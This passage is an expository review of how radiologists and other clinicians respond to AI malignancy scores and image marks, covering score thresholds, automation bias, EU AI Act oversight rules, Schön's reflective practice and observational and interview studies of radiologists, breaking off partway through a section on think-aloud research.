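# Inspecting the Image or Accepting the Score: How Clinicians Engage with AI Malignancy Scores

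## Malignancy scores and what it means to engage with them

Artificial intelligence (AI) software that analyses medical images can give clinicians a malignancy score, a number or category that rates how suspicious an image, or one region of it, is for cancer. Such software exists for mammograms (X-ray images of the breast), computed tomography (CT) scans of the lungs, magnetic resonance scans of the prostate and photographs of the skin. In most of these uses, a clinician, called the reader, still makes the decision. The reader is usually a radiologist but can also be a lung physician or dermatologist.

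Clinicians who use AI malignancy scores are expected to notice when the software is wrong. They can do that only by examining the image and comparing it with the score. Some do, while others accept or dismiss the score without going back to the image. Researchers in radiology, psychology and organisation studies have tried to establish how clinicians respond and why, and most of their evidence concerns cancers of the breast, lung, prostate and skin.

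### From image to screen

Many scoring tools are neural networks, programs that learn from large collections of images with known diagnoses. Lunit INSIGHT MMG, a mammography product that appears repeatedly in the research, was trained on more than 200,000 mammography cases from Korea, the United States and the United Kingdom. Its score estimates the likelihood of malignancy. *Optimizing Artificial Intelligence Thresholds for Mammographic Lesion Detection* lists the kinds of features behind the score: the shape of a mass, its margin, and the pattern of tiny calcium deposits.

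A standard mammogram consists of four images, two views of each breast. The software scores suspicious regions in each view from 0 to 100. In the Danish screening programme described in *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, each breast receives the score of its highest-scoring region, and the whole examination receives the higher of the two breast scores. A breast with one region at 60 and another at 20 therefore scores 60, and the second region does not affect the result.

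The last step applies a threshold. *Retrospective Review of Missed Cancer Detection and Its Mammography Findings* describes a version that reports any score under 10 only as "low", with no result of its own, and *Comparative analysis of diagnostic performance in mammography* treats scores under 10 as clinically insignificant. A reader who sees no mark cannot tell whether a region scored 9 or 0. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a case from a reader study in which the tool placed two marks of 35 on the left breast and a single mark of 10 on the right. If that last score had been one point lower, the right breast would have shown no marks.

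Thresholds also differ between users of one product. The Swedish study *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* flagged an examination only if it scored 40 or higher. At that threshold, the software cleared healthy women about as often as the average screening radiologist does. The same examination, scored 25 by the same Lunit network, would put a mark on the screen under the first rule but raise no flag under the second.

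Lung software from the company Optellum uses another format. A user selects a nodule, a small rounded spot in the lung, and the software returns a whole number from 1 to 10. Every selected nodule gets a score, so none is hidden by a display threshold. In *Malignancy risk stratification for pulmonary nodules*, Piskorski, Debic and colleagues (2025) applied the software to 422 nodules from 297 patients at a chest hospital in Heidelberg. Of these nodules, 105 were cancer. The table gives the risk that goes with each score and the nodules they found at that score.

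| Score | Risk attached to the score | Harmless nodules | Cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 47 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4% | 47 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.8% | 42 | 0 |
| 4 | 2% | 39 | 3 |
| 5 | 5.6% | 47 | 4 |
| 6 | 15% | 38 | 6 |
| 7 | 34% | 20 | 13 |
| 8 | 64% | 24 | 21 |
| 9 | 84% | 8 | 19 |
| 10 | 93% | 5 | 39 |

The steps on the scale are very uneven. A score of 5, in the middle of the scale, corresponds to a cancer risk of about one in eighteen, while the risk nearly doubles from 7 to 8. A score of 8 out of 10 corresponds to a 64% risk of cancer, not 80%. Even that figure may not fit local patients. Of the 45 Heidelberg nodules that scored 8, 21 (47%) were cancer, although 45 nodules are too few for a precise estimate. Similarly, a mammography score of 35% does not necessarily mean that 35 in every 100 such regions are cancer, because the proportion depends on how common cancer is among the women examined.

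Some tools suggest a category in place of a number. The usual scheme for breast images is BI-RADS, the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System of the American College of Radiology. Part of it describes the breast itself: in *Comparison of Diagnostic Performance in Mammography Assessment*, two radiologists used its letters a to d to separate fatty from dense breasts. The part that matters here is the assessment category, which ties a level of suspicion to a next step:

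- 0: the images are incomplete and the woman needs more imaging
- 1 and 2: nothing to report, or a finding that is certainly benign
- 3: probably benign, with a risk of at most 2%; the usual advice is an early repeat scan
- 4: suspicious, covering the wide range between 2% and 95%; the usual advice is a biopsy
- 5: highly suggestive of cancer, at 95% or more
- 6: a cancer that a biopsy has already proved

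When a tool suggests a category, such as a 4, and the reader then enters their own, the reader can copy the suggestion without effort because it already has the form of their conclusion. A reader given a lung score of 8 must at least turn the number into a decision about a biopsy or a follow-up scan. A mark on a mammogram directs attention to one place, and the reader learns nothing about the rest of the breast except that it didn't reach the threshold.

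### How a score can be wrong

Two measures describe how often a tool errs at a given cut-off. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the tool rates as suspicious, and specificity is the share of harmless findings that it rates as not suspicious.

sensitivity = cancers above the cut-off ÷ all cancers

specificity = harmless findings below the cut-off ÷ all harmless findings

The Heidelberg table shows that raising the cut-off score reduces false alarms but misses more cancers, and that no cut-off on the scale eliminates both errors. Piskorski and colleagues first counted scores of 5 or more as positive, with a score of 5 corresponding to a risk of about 5%. The software then detected 102 of the 105 cancers (97.1% sensitivity) but cleared only 175 of the 317 harmless nodules (55.2% specificity). With a cut-off of 8, corresponding to a risk of about 65%, it detected 79 cancers (75.2%) and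 cleared 280 harmless nodules (88.3%). The higher cut-off therefore produced 105 fewer false alarms but missed 23 more cancers.

A false-negative suggestion is an AI output that marks nothing, or gives a low score, where there is cancer. The three Heidelberg cancers that scored 4 are examples at either cut-off. Such an error can delay treatment. A false-positive suggestion marks or scores as suspicious something that is not cancer, such as the five harmless nodules that scored 10, and can lead to a needless biopsy. However, it also shows the reader where to check. When a mammography tool shows no mark, the reader has to find the cancer unprompted, on a screen that looks reassuring.

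### Why the reader counts as a safeguard

The argument for relying on readers is that people and software tend to fail on different images. The 2026 review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* attributes many human errors to perception, fatigue or distraction, and many AI errors to unfamiliar image types or missing context. These errors only partly overlap. A radiologist may also know things that an image score leaves out, such as an earlier operation or a recent infection.

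How many cancers are missed by both the software and the reader depends heavily on the reader's own judgment. The chance that both miss a cancer is the chance that the software misses it, multiplied by the chance that the reader misses it *given that the software has*. Suppose, for illustration, that the software misses 10 of every 100 cancers and a reader working alone misses 20. If the two kinds of miss were unrelated, 2 cancers in 100 would be missed by both. If the reader adopts whatever the software shows, the second probability rises to 1 and 10 cancers are missed, as many as with no reader at all. Real figures should fall somewhere between, since the errors overlap. Acting on every suspicion that either one raises also sends more healthy people for tests.

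Studies that compare readers with and without a score do not settle whether clinicians' review is an effective safeguard against the score's errors. *AI aids CT lung screening by assessing suspicious lung nodules* (Ridley, 2022) describes a study in which six radiologists and six lung physicians rated the nodules in 300 CT scans, then saw the Optellum score and could revise their ratings. The score helped them, raising their average sensitivity at the 65% risk threshold from 52.3% to 63.1%. But an average like this can rise even if readers catch very few of the score's errors.

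Regulators nevertheless rely on the reader's own review. Innolitics' *K211678* (2021), a copy of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) record for the Lunit mammography product, describes an aid for physicians to consult after they complete their initial read, not a substitute for a full review. The Danish screening study, by contrast, calls the product a concurrent reading aid, which would mean that readers see its marks while still forming a view. The order matters because a reader who has already reached a judgment can compare it with the score.

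The best-known threat to the safeguard is automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence, including one's own observation. The concept predates current AI; psychologists studied it in aviation and other settings. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) note in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the psychological literature treats it mainly as a problem of attention, and they list tiredness, workload, training, screen design and accountability for the outcome among its likely causes. Because automation bias is a tendency, a single decision cannot establish it. A reader who adopts a wrong score on one scan may have been biased, or may have found the image ambiguous and reasonably relied on the score.

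Its opposite is algorithmic aversion, a distrust that leads people to discount an AI tool's output even when it is correct. The same person can show both over time. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes how an expert who starts out sceptical may come to rely on a tool as it becomes familiar, and may lose confidence in their own reading.

### The legal duty of human oversight

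Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people in charge of oversight must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output in any particular situation. They must also be able to remain aware of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the article calls automation bias.

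The duty does not yet bind makers of medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start date for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The law firm Taylor Wessing confirms, in *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, that medical devices remain under the high-risk rules, which were previously due to apply to them from 2 August 2027. The amendments do not change the wording of Article 14, as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) edition shows.

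Two provisions could narrow the reach of Article 14. A system already on the market before the start date is exempt until its maker significantly changes the design, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Hospitals could therefore keep using today's scoring tools for years without Article 14 applying to them. The Commission may also limit certain requirements, including Article 14, where product law already gives equal or better protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases.

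Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that the wording will have much effect even where it applies. The Act makes the provider, the company that supplies the system, responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias. The provider controls the screen design and the instructions, but the hospital controls workload and working conditions, which also contribute to the bias. The hospital's own duty under the Act is to assign oversight to competent people. A provider might read the article as requiring only a warning notice. One that takes the duty very seriously could instead lead readers to overcorrect and discount good advice. The duty is also hard to enforce, because proving bias often requires knowing what the unbiased decision would have been.

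The article also does not describe what a person overseeing a single score should do with it. That person can be aware of automation bias and still never open the image. An older idea from the study of professional work is more useful for describing what overseeing a score involves.

### Schön's reflective practice

Donald Schön, an American scholar of professional education, wanted to know how skilled people think while they work. In *Educating the Reflective Practitioner*, a talk to education researchers, Schön (1987) started from what he called knowing-in-action, the ability to do the right thing without being able to explain it. He asked his audience which way to turn the wheel of a bicycle that is falling to the left. The answer is left, but people who got it wrong could presumably still ride.

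Reflection-in-action begins when something unexpected interrupts this smooth performance. Schön describes it as making new sense of a surprise through a small experiment, while there is still time to act differently. It is often tacit, as in his favourite example of a jazz player who hears an unfamiliar phrase and responds to it. Studying the episode, which he calls reflection on reflection-in-action, is a separate activity that requires words.

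One of his stories resembles the situation of a reader with a score. Seven teachers watched a videotape of two boys with a wall between them. One boy described a pattern of coloured blocks and the other tried to build it. The second boy's pattern went badly wrong, and the teachers concluded that he was a slow learner who could not follow directions. Then a colleague suspected the instructions were at fault. When the teachers replayed the tape, they heard the first boy ask for a green square, though the only squares were orange. After that they saw the second boy as remarkably good at improvising from impossible directions.

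The teachers had already judged the boy to be slow, and that explained everything they saw until someone went back to the tape. When they replayed it, they had to look for the reason behind what he did and let themselves be surprised by it. Otherwise, they could have just collected more evidence that he was slow. As a working definition for image reading, reflective engagement means inspecting the image, comparing one's own reasons with the AI output, and being ready to move toward the score or away from it. Inspection includes the areas the software did not mark as well as those it did. This definition overlaps with what Lebovitz and colleagues, who studied radiologists at work, call AI interrogation practices, the steps by which experts relate an AI result to their own judgment.

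A radiologist might experiment on the spot by changing the contrast, taking a new measurement or looking at last year's scan. The later, verbal reflection might come when the biopsy result arrives, or at a meeting where colleagues review a missed cancer.

The definition departs from Schön only in not tying reflection to surprise. A score that matches the reader's first impression is unsurprising, but the reader and the software may both have missed the same cancer. Reflective engagement therefore has to include some inspection even when nothing seems wrong, which is harder to sustain over a long list of mostly healthy patients. Schön's point about tacit thought also suggests that researchers should be careful about judging engagement by what radiologists say, because an experienced radiologist may test a score against the image in seconds without comment, while another may give good reasons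 for a decision already made.

### One nodule, four readers

In this invented case, four readers each examine a former smoker's chest CT scan and find a solid 9 mm nodule in the right upper lobe. All four think it is probably harmless and plan a follow-up scan. They then open the result from an AI tool that both finds nodules and scores them for malignancy. The tool has marked only this nodule and scored it 8 out of 10.

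The disagreement is reasonable. In the Heidelberg sample, only 11 of the 128 nodules between 7 and 10 mm (about 9%) were cancerous, so the nodule's size supports the readers' first view. Among nodules with a score of 8, close to half were cancerous.

One reader accepts the score and changes the plan to a biopsy without reopening the images. Another dismisses the score because he thinks the software overcalls small nodules, so he keeps his plan and doesn't reopen the images either. A third goes straight to the marked nodule, enlarges it, decides that the edge looks irregular, and orders a biopsy without looking anywhere else in the images.

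The reflective reader considers what the software might have detected that he missed. He checks the nodule's edge for spiculation, fine spikes extending into the surrounding lung, which Piskorski and colleagues saw in 60% of cancers and 15% of harmless nodules. He checks whether the nodule lies against a fissure, one of the folds between the lobes, because all 29 such nodules in Heidelberg were harmless. He looks for calcium, because the criteria for the FDA-approved version of the Optellum software exclude calcified nodules, and a score for one would mean little. He compares the scan with an earlier one, then rechecks the rest of both lungs, where the software has marked nothing. He may then decide on a biopsy or keep to the original plan.

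Suppose now that the software has erred, in either of two ways. The table shows what each response could add to the first reading.

| Response | What the reader does after seeing the 8 | If the marked nodule is harmless | If there is an unmarked cancer elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Adopts the score without checking the image | Cannot catch the error | Cannot catch the error |
| Dismissal | Rejects the score without checking the image | Escapes the error by luck | Cannot catch the error |
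| Looking only at the marked spot | Examines the nodule and nothing else | Could catch the error | Cannot catch the error |
| Reflective engagement | Examines the nodule and the rest of the lungs, and weighs reasons on both sides | Could catch the error | Could catch the error |

The dismissing reader was lucky, but the same habit would make him reject a correct score of 8. The reflective reader could catch a wrong score, but no one can promise that he will, and he might even talk himself into rejecting a correct one. Piskorski and colleagues point out that harmless and malignant nodules often look alike; 48 of their harmless nodules had spikes, and 42 of the cancers had none.

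If the software had instead given the nodule a 3, and the nodule were cancer, the readers would have been at greater risk of missing it. All four already thought it harmless, and the score would have matched their judgment. Only a reader who inspects the image even when the score matches their own view would have had a chance of noticing the cancer.

The reader who examined only the marked spot looked at the right part of the image, but it is less clear what she was looking for. If she wanted to find whatever had led to the score of 8, almost any small irregularity would have satisfied her, and her look could only have confirmed the score. If she was prepared to find a smooth edge and stay with the follow-up scan, the same few seconds would have been a real test of the score, though only at one spot. Looking is therefore not the same as reflecting, even though a recording of her eye movements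 might be identical in both cases.

A reader can also agree with the score without simply accepting it. The accepting reader and the reflective reader may both write "biopsy" in the report, one because the score was 8 and the other because he found spikes he had overlooked. Careful readers will often agree with a good tool. Of the 44 Heidelberg nodules with a score of 10, 39 were cancer, so someone who checked every one thoroughly should have agreed with the software most of the time. A researcher who counts each agreement as blind trust will therefore overstate the problem. Counting each disagreement as vigilance is no safer, since the reader who dismissed the score disagreed with it without looking.

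## Watching radiologists at work with AI tools

Someone sitting beside a radiologist can see whether they reopen the images, which parts they return to and whether they then change the report, as well as the final decision. For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) watched 40 radiologists in the chest, breast and children's imaging departments of a large teaching hospital in an American city, which they call Urbanside. They observed for more than 500 hours over ten months, starting in January 2019. They took notes on more than 1,000 cases and held 33 interviews, 21 of them informal conversations during work or short breaks.

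Urbanside trains students and junior doctors, so its radiologists often explained their reasoning aloud without a researcher asking them to. The team could therefore study their speech as well as their behaviour, although a radiologist with a student watching may check more carefully than one working alone. Not all of the 1,000 cases involved AI. *Diagnostic Doubt and Artificial Intelligence* (Lebovitz, 2019), an interim report on the same fieldwork, states that about a third of the roughly 500 decisions observed by then did.

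Each department had its own tool, and all three used neural networks. The chest tool drew a circle around a suspected nodule on a CT scan. The mammography tool placed a star on a suspected mass, a triangle on suspicious calcium deposits and a plus sign where it found both. The children's tool estimated bone age, the maturity of a child's skeleton, from an X-ray of the hand. Doctors use bone age when they consider growth hormone treatment.

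The hospital had bought both cancer tools several years earlier, and staff still called them CAD (computer-aided detection), a name from older generations of such software. None of the tools in the study gave explanations for its results, and neither cancer tool produced a malignancy score. The study therefore provides direct evidence of how radiologists respond to marks on an image, but only indirect evidence of how they respond to a score.

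In all three departments, readers formed their own view before they looked at the AI result. In published tests, each tool had performed about as well as radiologists, yet in most of the observed cases the AI result differed from the reader's view. This is possible because a tool can find as many cancers as a radiologist and still mark many harmless spots. With both cancer tools, the most common disagreement was a mark on something the reader had not flagged. Less often, the tool did not mark something the reader found suspicious.

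### How chest radiologists handled a disagreement

Chest radiologists did a demanding search for nodules before they saw any AI result. A CT scan shows the lungs as a stack of thin slices, in which hundreds of small white circles may be normal tissue or bone. They scrolled quickly through 5 mm slices, then more slowly through 1 mm slices. To tell a nodule from a blood vessel, they followed the spot through neighbouring slices, since a vessel continues and a nodule ends abruptly.

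They left the AI marks until the end. One chest radiologist told Lebovitz that with the marks on from the start, "my eyes just pop straight to what they marked". When a circle then appeared on something they had not flagged, they used the same techniques as in their own search:

1. They zoomed in on the marked region.
2. They scrolled forward and backward through the adjacent slices to examine the surrounding tissue.
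3. They changed the contrast to judge the spot's size, shape and density.
4. They opened earlier scans to see whether it had changed.
5. They adopted the mark, overruled it, or combined it with their first reading to reach a new conclusion.

In one case, the tool marked three possible nodules that a radiologist had not flagged. He examined each, overruled one and added the other two to his findings. Another radiologist looked briefly at two unexpected marks, overruled both, and could explain that they were normal parts of bones protruding into the image.

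Lebovitz and colleagues call these steps AI interrogation practices. The phrase is slightly misleading, because the radiologists could not question the software and never learned why it had circled a spot. They examined the image instead. Lebovitz and colleagues call the resulting way of working engaged augmentation, in which readers regularly relate the AI result to their own judgment and are willing to change that judgment. In unengaged "augmentation" (their quotation marks), readers open the result but do not connect it with their own reasoning.

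The chest radiologists valued the tool enough to wait for it. When a technical fault kept the AI results for one scan from loading, a radiologist messaged the technician, then phoned, and read another case while she waited. After learning that the service was down, she scrolled through the scan several more times before reluctantly writing her report without the AI results.

However, the readers did this careful checking when they disagreed with the tool. When both found nothing, the reader felt relieved and moved on to the report. One reader said, "then okay, we're good". The chest department fell short of reflective engagement in these cases. If both had missed a nodule, the tool's result would only have made the reader more confident.

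Lebovitz's interim report is less favourable to the chest department. It groups chest and breast radiologists together and describes both as pausing briefly over the marks, judging most to be false alarms and rarely changing a diagnosis. In the 2022 article, chest radiologists regularly update their opinions. The later account draws on about twice as many cases and treats the two departments separately, which may explain the difference. There is good evidence that chest radiologists examined the marked areas, but weaker evidence that this often altered the diagnosis, because neither account reports how often they changed a report because of a mark.

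### Quick dismissals in the breast department

Breast radiologists at Urbanside each read the images of more than 100 patients on a typical day and averaged less than three minutes per case. When the tool marked an area they had already judged normal, they usually glanced at it and moved on, which one of them called "blowing it off". They held to their own judgment just as firmly when the tool left a suspicious area unmarked. One radiologist explained that a missing mark would be no reason to cancel a biopsy.

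Keeping a biopsy plan despite a missing AI mark protects the patient when the AI misses a cancer, but only if the radiologist has already spotted it. Dismissing the AI's extra marks spares patients needless tests, but the radiologist may also dismiss a mark on a cancer they overlooked.

Some of these quick rejections may have followed a proper inspection. The readers had just searched the whole mammogram, zooming in region by region. One radiologist rejected a mark because she had already found the same mass on images from a couple of years before. A glance may be enough in such a case, but it would be a failure if the reader had never properly looked at the marked spot. An observer who sees only the glance cannot always tell whether the reader had already inspected that spot.

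The breast radiologists had a low opinion of the tool because, they said, it marked scars and stable calcium deposits. After years of such marks, they no longer expected to learn anything from it. Some conceded that it was better than they were at detecting tiny calcifications in dense breasts. Lebovitz and colleagues did not measure how often the marks were right, so their study cannot establish whether the advice the radiologists were ignoring was good or bad.

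They also had no long-term patient outcomes. In one case, a radiologist called a woman back for more images because of an area the tool had not marked. A week later, a colleague examined the new images and judged the area benign. If the first radiologist had given more weight to the missing mark, the woman might have avoided the extra visit, but only years of follow-up could confirm that she was healthy. Using other experts' opinions as the standard would not fully solve the problem. In a companion article, *Is AI Ground Truth Really 'True'?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) warn against treating the labels used in AI models as objective when the knowledge behind them is uncertain.

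### Did the bone-age readers accept the results?

The children's department, which used AI to estimate bone age rather than to look for cancer, shows how readers behave when the AI result is already in their report. For this task, a radiologist compares an X-ray of the hand with a textbook of standard images, one for each year of age. When a radiologist at Urbanside opened a case, the X-ray appeared on the central monitor and the report on a side monitor, with the tool's estimate already filled in. Readers had to change the estimate only if they disagreed with it. The cancer tools, by contrast, showed their marks only after a click.

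This arrangement seems likely to encourage acceptance, and parts of the 2022 article suggest that it did. The introduction describes breast and bone-age radiologists as either regularly ignoring the AI result or accepting it without much reflection, and the discussion mentions both blind acceptance and blind ignoring. But the findings section contains no clear case of blind acceptance. The bone-age radiologists described there look again at the X-ray and the textbook, and rarely change their minds.

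Figures in the interim report are consistent with this. Radiologists corrected the tool's estimate in more than 68% of cases, and in about a third of cases the estimate roughly matched their first view. If both figures describe the same set of cases, they account for nearly all of them, leaving few in which a radiologist disagreed with the tool but accepted its estimate anyway. The 68% probably overstates real disagreement, though. The textbook standards are a year apart and the tool reported years and months, so some of the smallest corrections, of a single month, may have been little more than rounding.

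The tool influenced the readers in less obvious ways. One radiologist estimated 14 years but was content to report 14 years 2 months, because the difference was tiny compared with the normal variation among children. Another began giving her own estimates in years and months after the tool arrived, although the textbook is not that precise. A third told Lebovitz that she sometimes moved her estimate closer to the tool's. The tool had changed what they considered a reasonable answer, though none of them simply copied a result.

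Both accounts include the case of a radiologist who judged a boy's bone age to be between 8 and 9 years, while the tool put it close to 10. She went back to the textbook, checked the 10-year standard and kept her own estimate. According to the interim report, she said she sometimes changed her mind after seeing the tool's result. This was reflective engagement, since she rechecked the evidence and was open to changing her view, although the 2022 article uses the case to illustrate readers who do not interrogate the AI result. She had only one X-ray and a book, so there was less for an observer to see.

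A chest radiologist who examined a mark and then overruled it counted as engaged, but this radiologist did not. The paper's distinction therefore seems to depend partly on how many ways a reader has to examine the evidence and partly on how often readers in the department change their minds.

Lebovitz and colleagues also argue that unengaged augmentation is close to automation, because no one connects the AI result with human expertise. That would be true of readers who accept every result, but the unengaged readers they observed mostly ignored the tool and made the decision almost entirely themselves. The AI results, right or wrong, could therefore have little effect.

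### Why the departments differed

Lebovitz and colleagues found no important differences in attitude between the departments. All three welcomed new technology, and the bone-age radiologists had been especially enthusiastic about their tool. The article also reports that junior and senior radiologists used the tools in similar ways. In the interim report, however, some senior radiologists consulted the marks less consistently, and one in the breast department admitted to skipping them when rushed, while trainees relied on them more. Experience also mattered at another radiology practice, where *How AI Helps to Compile Human Intelligence* (Pieper, 2025) reports a strong distinction between specialists and non-specialists using a diagnostic AI tool. Seniority may therefore still affect how individuals respond, even if it does not explain the gap between departments.

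*Inspecting the Image or Accepting the Score* suggests three possible causes: how much the tool reduces the reader's uncertainty, how much time the reader has, and how rich the image evidence is. The table compares the departments on these and related points.

| | Chest | Breast | Bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence to examine | Many CT slices with adjustable contrast, earlier scans | Four flat and four three-dimensional images, earlier mammograms, sometimes ultrasound | One X-ray and a textbook |
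| Workload | High, but no figure given | Over 100 patients a day, under three minutes each | Up to seven or eight bone ages a day, among 40 to 50 other cases |
| Main doubt before seeing the AI result | Whether they had found every nodule | Whether a finding was malignant | Little doubt |
| AI result | Circle on one spot | Shape on one spot | Age in years and months |
| Opinion of the tool | A valuable second look | Too many false alarms | Hard to relate to their own method |
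| Usual response to disagreement | Examined the spot, then adopted or overruled the mark | Glanced at the spot and dismissed the mark | Looked again at the same X-ray and kept their estimate |

Time pressure cannot be the whole explanation, because the bone-age radiologists also rarely used the AI result, though they had far fewer cases a day than the breast radiologists. Rich image evidence is also not enough to get radiologists to check the AI's output. The breast radiologists could zoom in, scroll through three-dimensional views and open mammograms from previous years, but they seldom did so for an AI mark.

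How much radiologists valued the tool fits all three departments better. Chest radiologists thought checking the marks was worth the time, and the others mostly did not. But this opinion could be a result of their habits as well as a cause. Readers who examine every mark will sometimes find a nodule they had missed and think more highly of the tool, which is unlikely to happen to those who have stopped examining the marks. The study cannot separate these influences because it covered only three departments, which differed in several ways at once.

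The comparison also suggests that it matters whether the AI result addresses the reader's main concern. Chest radiologists mainly feared missing a nodule. A circle addressed that fear directly, and they could check it by scrolling through a few slices. Breast radiologists struggled more with deciding whether a finding was malignant, and a triangle on the image gave them no reasons for calling it malignant or benign. The bone-age estimate covered the whole hand, so it did not direct the reader to a particular bone. A saliency map, a coloured overlay showing which parts of an image most influenced the output, was technically possible for that tool, but Urbanside had not installed it.

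If this is right, the chest department's good habits may not carry over to malignancy scores. A radiologist cannot test a score of 8 out of 10 by checking whether the spot continues into the next slice. Looking for spikes or growth would take longer and often be inconclusive, which could discourage radiologists from trying.

Checking the AI results took extra time in all three departments, even for simple cases. Radiologists normally ask a colleague for a second opinion only when in doubt, but the tools gave one for every patient. Lebovitz and colleagues warn that managers who buy AI to save time may press radiologists to spend less time on each case, which would leave them less able to examine the results.

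### Later studies of tools in use

Urbanside was one well-resourced hospital, and its tools are now at least seven years old. More recent studies cover newer software in other countries, but they mostly rely on clinicians' own accounts of what they do. Interviews can reveal why a clinician distrusts a tool, but one who reports "checking" every mark could mean a full re-examination or a glance like those seen in Urbanside's breast department.

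Naicker, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support System in Radiology*, studied a public hospital in Brisbane, Australia, that introduced an AI tool for chest CT. They held 43 interviews (16 before the tool arrived, 9 during its introduction and 18 in the year after) with radiologists, trainees and the radiographers who operate the scanners. They did not observe anyone reading scans or analyse usage records, and they recommend that future studies do both.

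The Brisbane radiologists worked with the same kind of rich image as Urbanside's chest department, but their responses varied much more. Some described comparing the tool's nodules with their own, while others ignored its output. They complained of false alarms, extra series of images to scroll through and late results. One trainee dismissed the tool's performance as "just a splatter approach". One consultant held back finished reports for hours in case new AI results arrived. These accounts strengthen the case that a rich image does not lead readers to inspect it when they consider the tool unreliable. They are less useful for tracing change over time, because only nine people gave interviews at more than one stage.

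Concern about legal liability had a different effect. One consultant said that radiologists must review and comment on whatever appears on the screen, so the extra AI images gave them more work. Such a rule might make them look at every mark, but it could also lead to quick, defensive checks.

In *Radiology Staff Experiences With Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Radiology Practice*, Nilsen, Svedberg and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 staff members at a Swedish hospital, seven of them radiologists, about an AI tool whose uses included finding blood clots in the lungs. The staff trusted the tool highly and seemed relatively untroubled by its lack of explanations, though a similar lack had frustrated the radiologists at Urbanside. Nilsen and colleagues attribute this trust to the tool's consistent performance. They did not observe anyone using it, however, and they caution that people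 who volunteered for an interview may have been unusually favourable to AI.

One of the Swedish radiologists described reading the images in parallel with the tool and trusting it more whenever the two readings matched. The radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* described a similar routine for chest X-rays, returning to the film after seeing the AI result. Matching results are reasonable grounds for some trust, but they do not test how the tool performs on the cancers or clots that the radiologist also misses.

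Clinicians who check a tool and find that it performs well may eventually check it less. Farič, Hinder and colleagues (2023), in *Early experiences of integrating an artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support system*, studied software that detects, classifies and measures lung nodules in British hospitals. They interviewed 39 people, including 22 clinicians and other hospital staff. Their abstract also mentions observations, but the methods section describes an interview study. Experienced readers said they assessed the software's suggestions critically and compensated for its known limits. But one consultant reported that, as colleagues grew more confident in the software, they did not always carry out their usual in-depth checks, because they knew "the system will do it". This remark is second-hand and comes from one hospital, and the researchers initially recruited through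 contacts supplied by the software company. Still, it describes a risk that Urbanside's breast radiologists hardly faced, given their low opinion of their tool.

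## What clinicians say while and after deciding

A radiologist who glances at an AI mark and moves on may have a good reason that an observer can't see. Researchers can ask for such reasons in think-aloud studies, where clinicians voice their thoughts as they work through a case, or in interviews, where clinicians describe afterwards how they reached a decision or how they usually reach one.

### Collecting and coding the words

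The standard think-aloud instruction asks people to "say out loud everything that you say to yourself silently" and to act as if they were alone (reproduced in Helle, 2017, *Prospects and Pitfalls in Combining Eye-Tracking Data and Verbal Reports*). The researcher then mostly keeps quiet. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, two clinicians thought aloud about AI explanations, and the researcher could speak only if they fell silent for about ten seconds.

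The researcher then transcribes the recording, divides it into short segments in time order and codes each one. Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues (2020) did this in *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions?* with physicians who had to say whether a patient had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease. They coded "There's definitely COPD" as forming a hypothesis and another physician's "but the tool tells me something else now" as detecting a problem. Because the segments are in order, a researcher can check whether a physician went back to the image between noticing a disagreement and settling it.

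An interviewer usually works from a list of topics and follows up on the answers. One interview can cover years of practice, including habits and worries that a clinician would never mention in the middle of a case. But the answers depend on memory. According to Helle, people can recall their train of thought fairly accurately after a task of five to ten seconds, and reading a mammogram or a CT scan generally takes longer. A clinician describing how they use AI is summarising hundreds of readings, few of which they can remember in detail.

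### What words leave out or change

Readers make some judgments too quickly to describe as they make them. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* describes a first stage of about a second in which a reader may take in the whole image without moving their eyes. A reader who then says "nodule" has reported the result but not how they reached it. A transcript that never mentions the rest of the lungs is therefore weak evidence that the reader ignored them.

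Talking can also change how people do a task. *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?* (2011) combines 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants, each comparing people who spoke with people who worked in silence. Thinking aloud made almost no difference to performance (a correlation of –0.03), but people who had to describe or explain their thoughts did better than the silent groups. A researcher who asks "Why do you disagree with the AI?" may therefore prompt a comparison that the clinician would not otherwise have made. Both kinds of talking also tended to slow people down, which could give clinicians more time to notice something in an image.

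Researchers can avoid this interference by asking for the thoughts afterwards. In *Dual processing theory and expertsʼ reasoning*, experts talked through exam questions immediately after answering them, so that speaking would not disturb fast, intuitive reasoning. This method relies more on memory and makes it easier for people to describe a decision as more orderly than it was.

Clinicians also know what a good doctor is supposed to say. Those who accept scores without inspecting the image are unlikely to tell a researcher, and may not be aware that they do it. This affects interviews most, because clinicians tend to answer general questions about their practice with general principles. It can also affect think-aloud sessions, since physicians who know a researcher is listening may check more than usual.

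### Physicians with right and wrong advice

Jussupow and colleagues studied 68 beginners (medical students and doctors in their first year of practice) and 12 radiologists who averaged about nine years' experience. In the main experiment, 47 of the beginners each diagnosed three patients. Two specialists had chosen the cases because the diagnosis was clear. For the first patient, participants saw only a CT image. For the other two, they also saw a table of lung measurements that software had predicted from the image, and a recommendation of "COPD" or "NO COPD".

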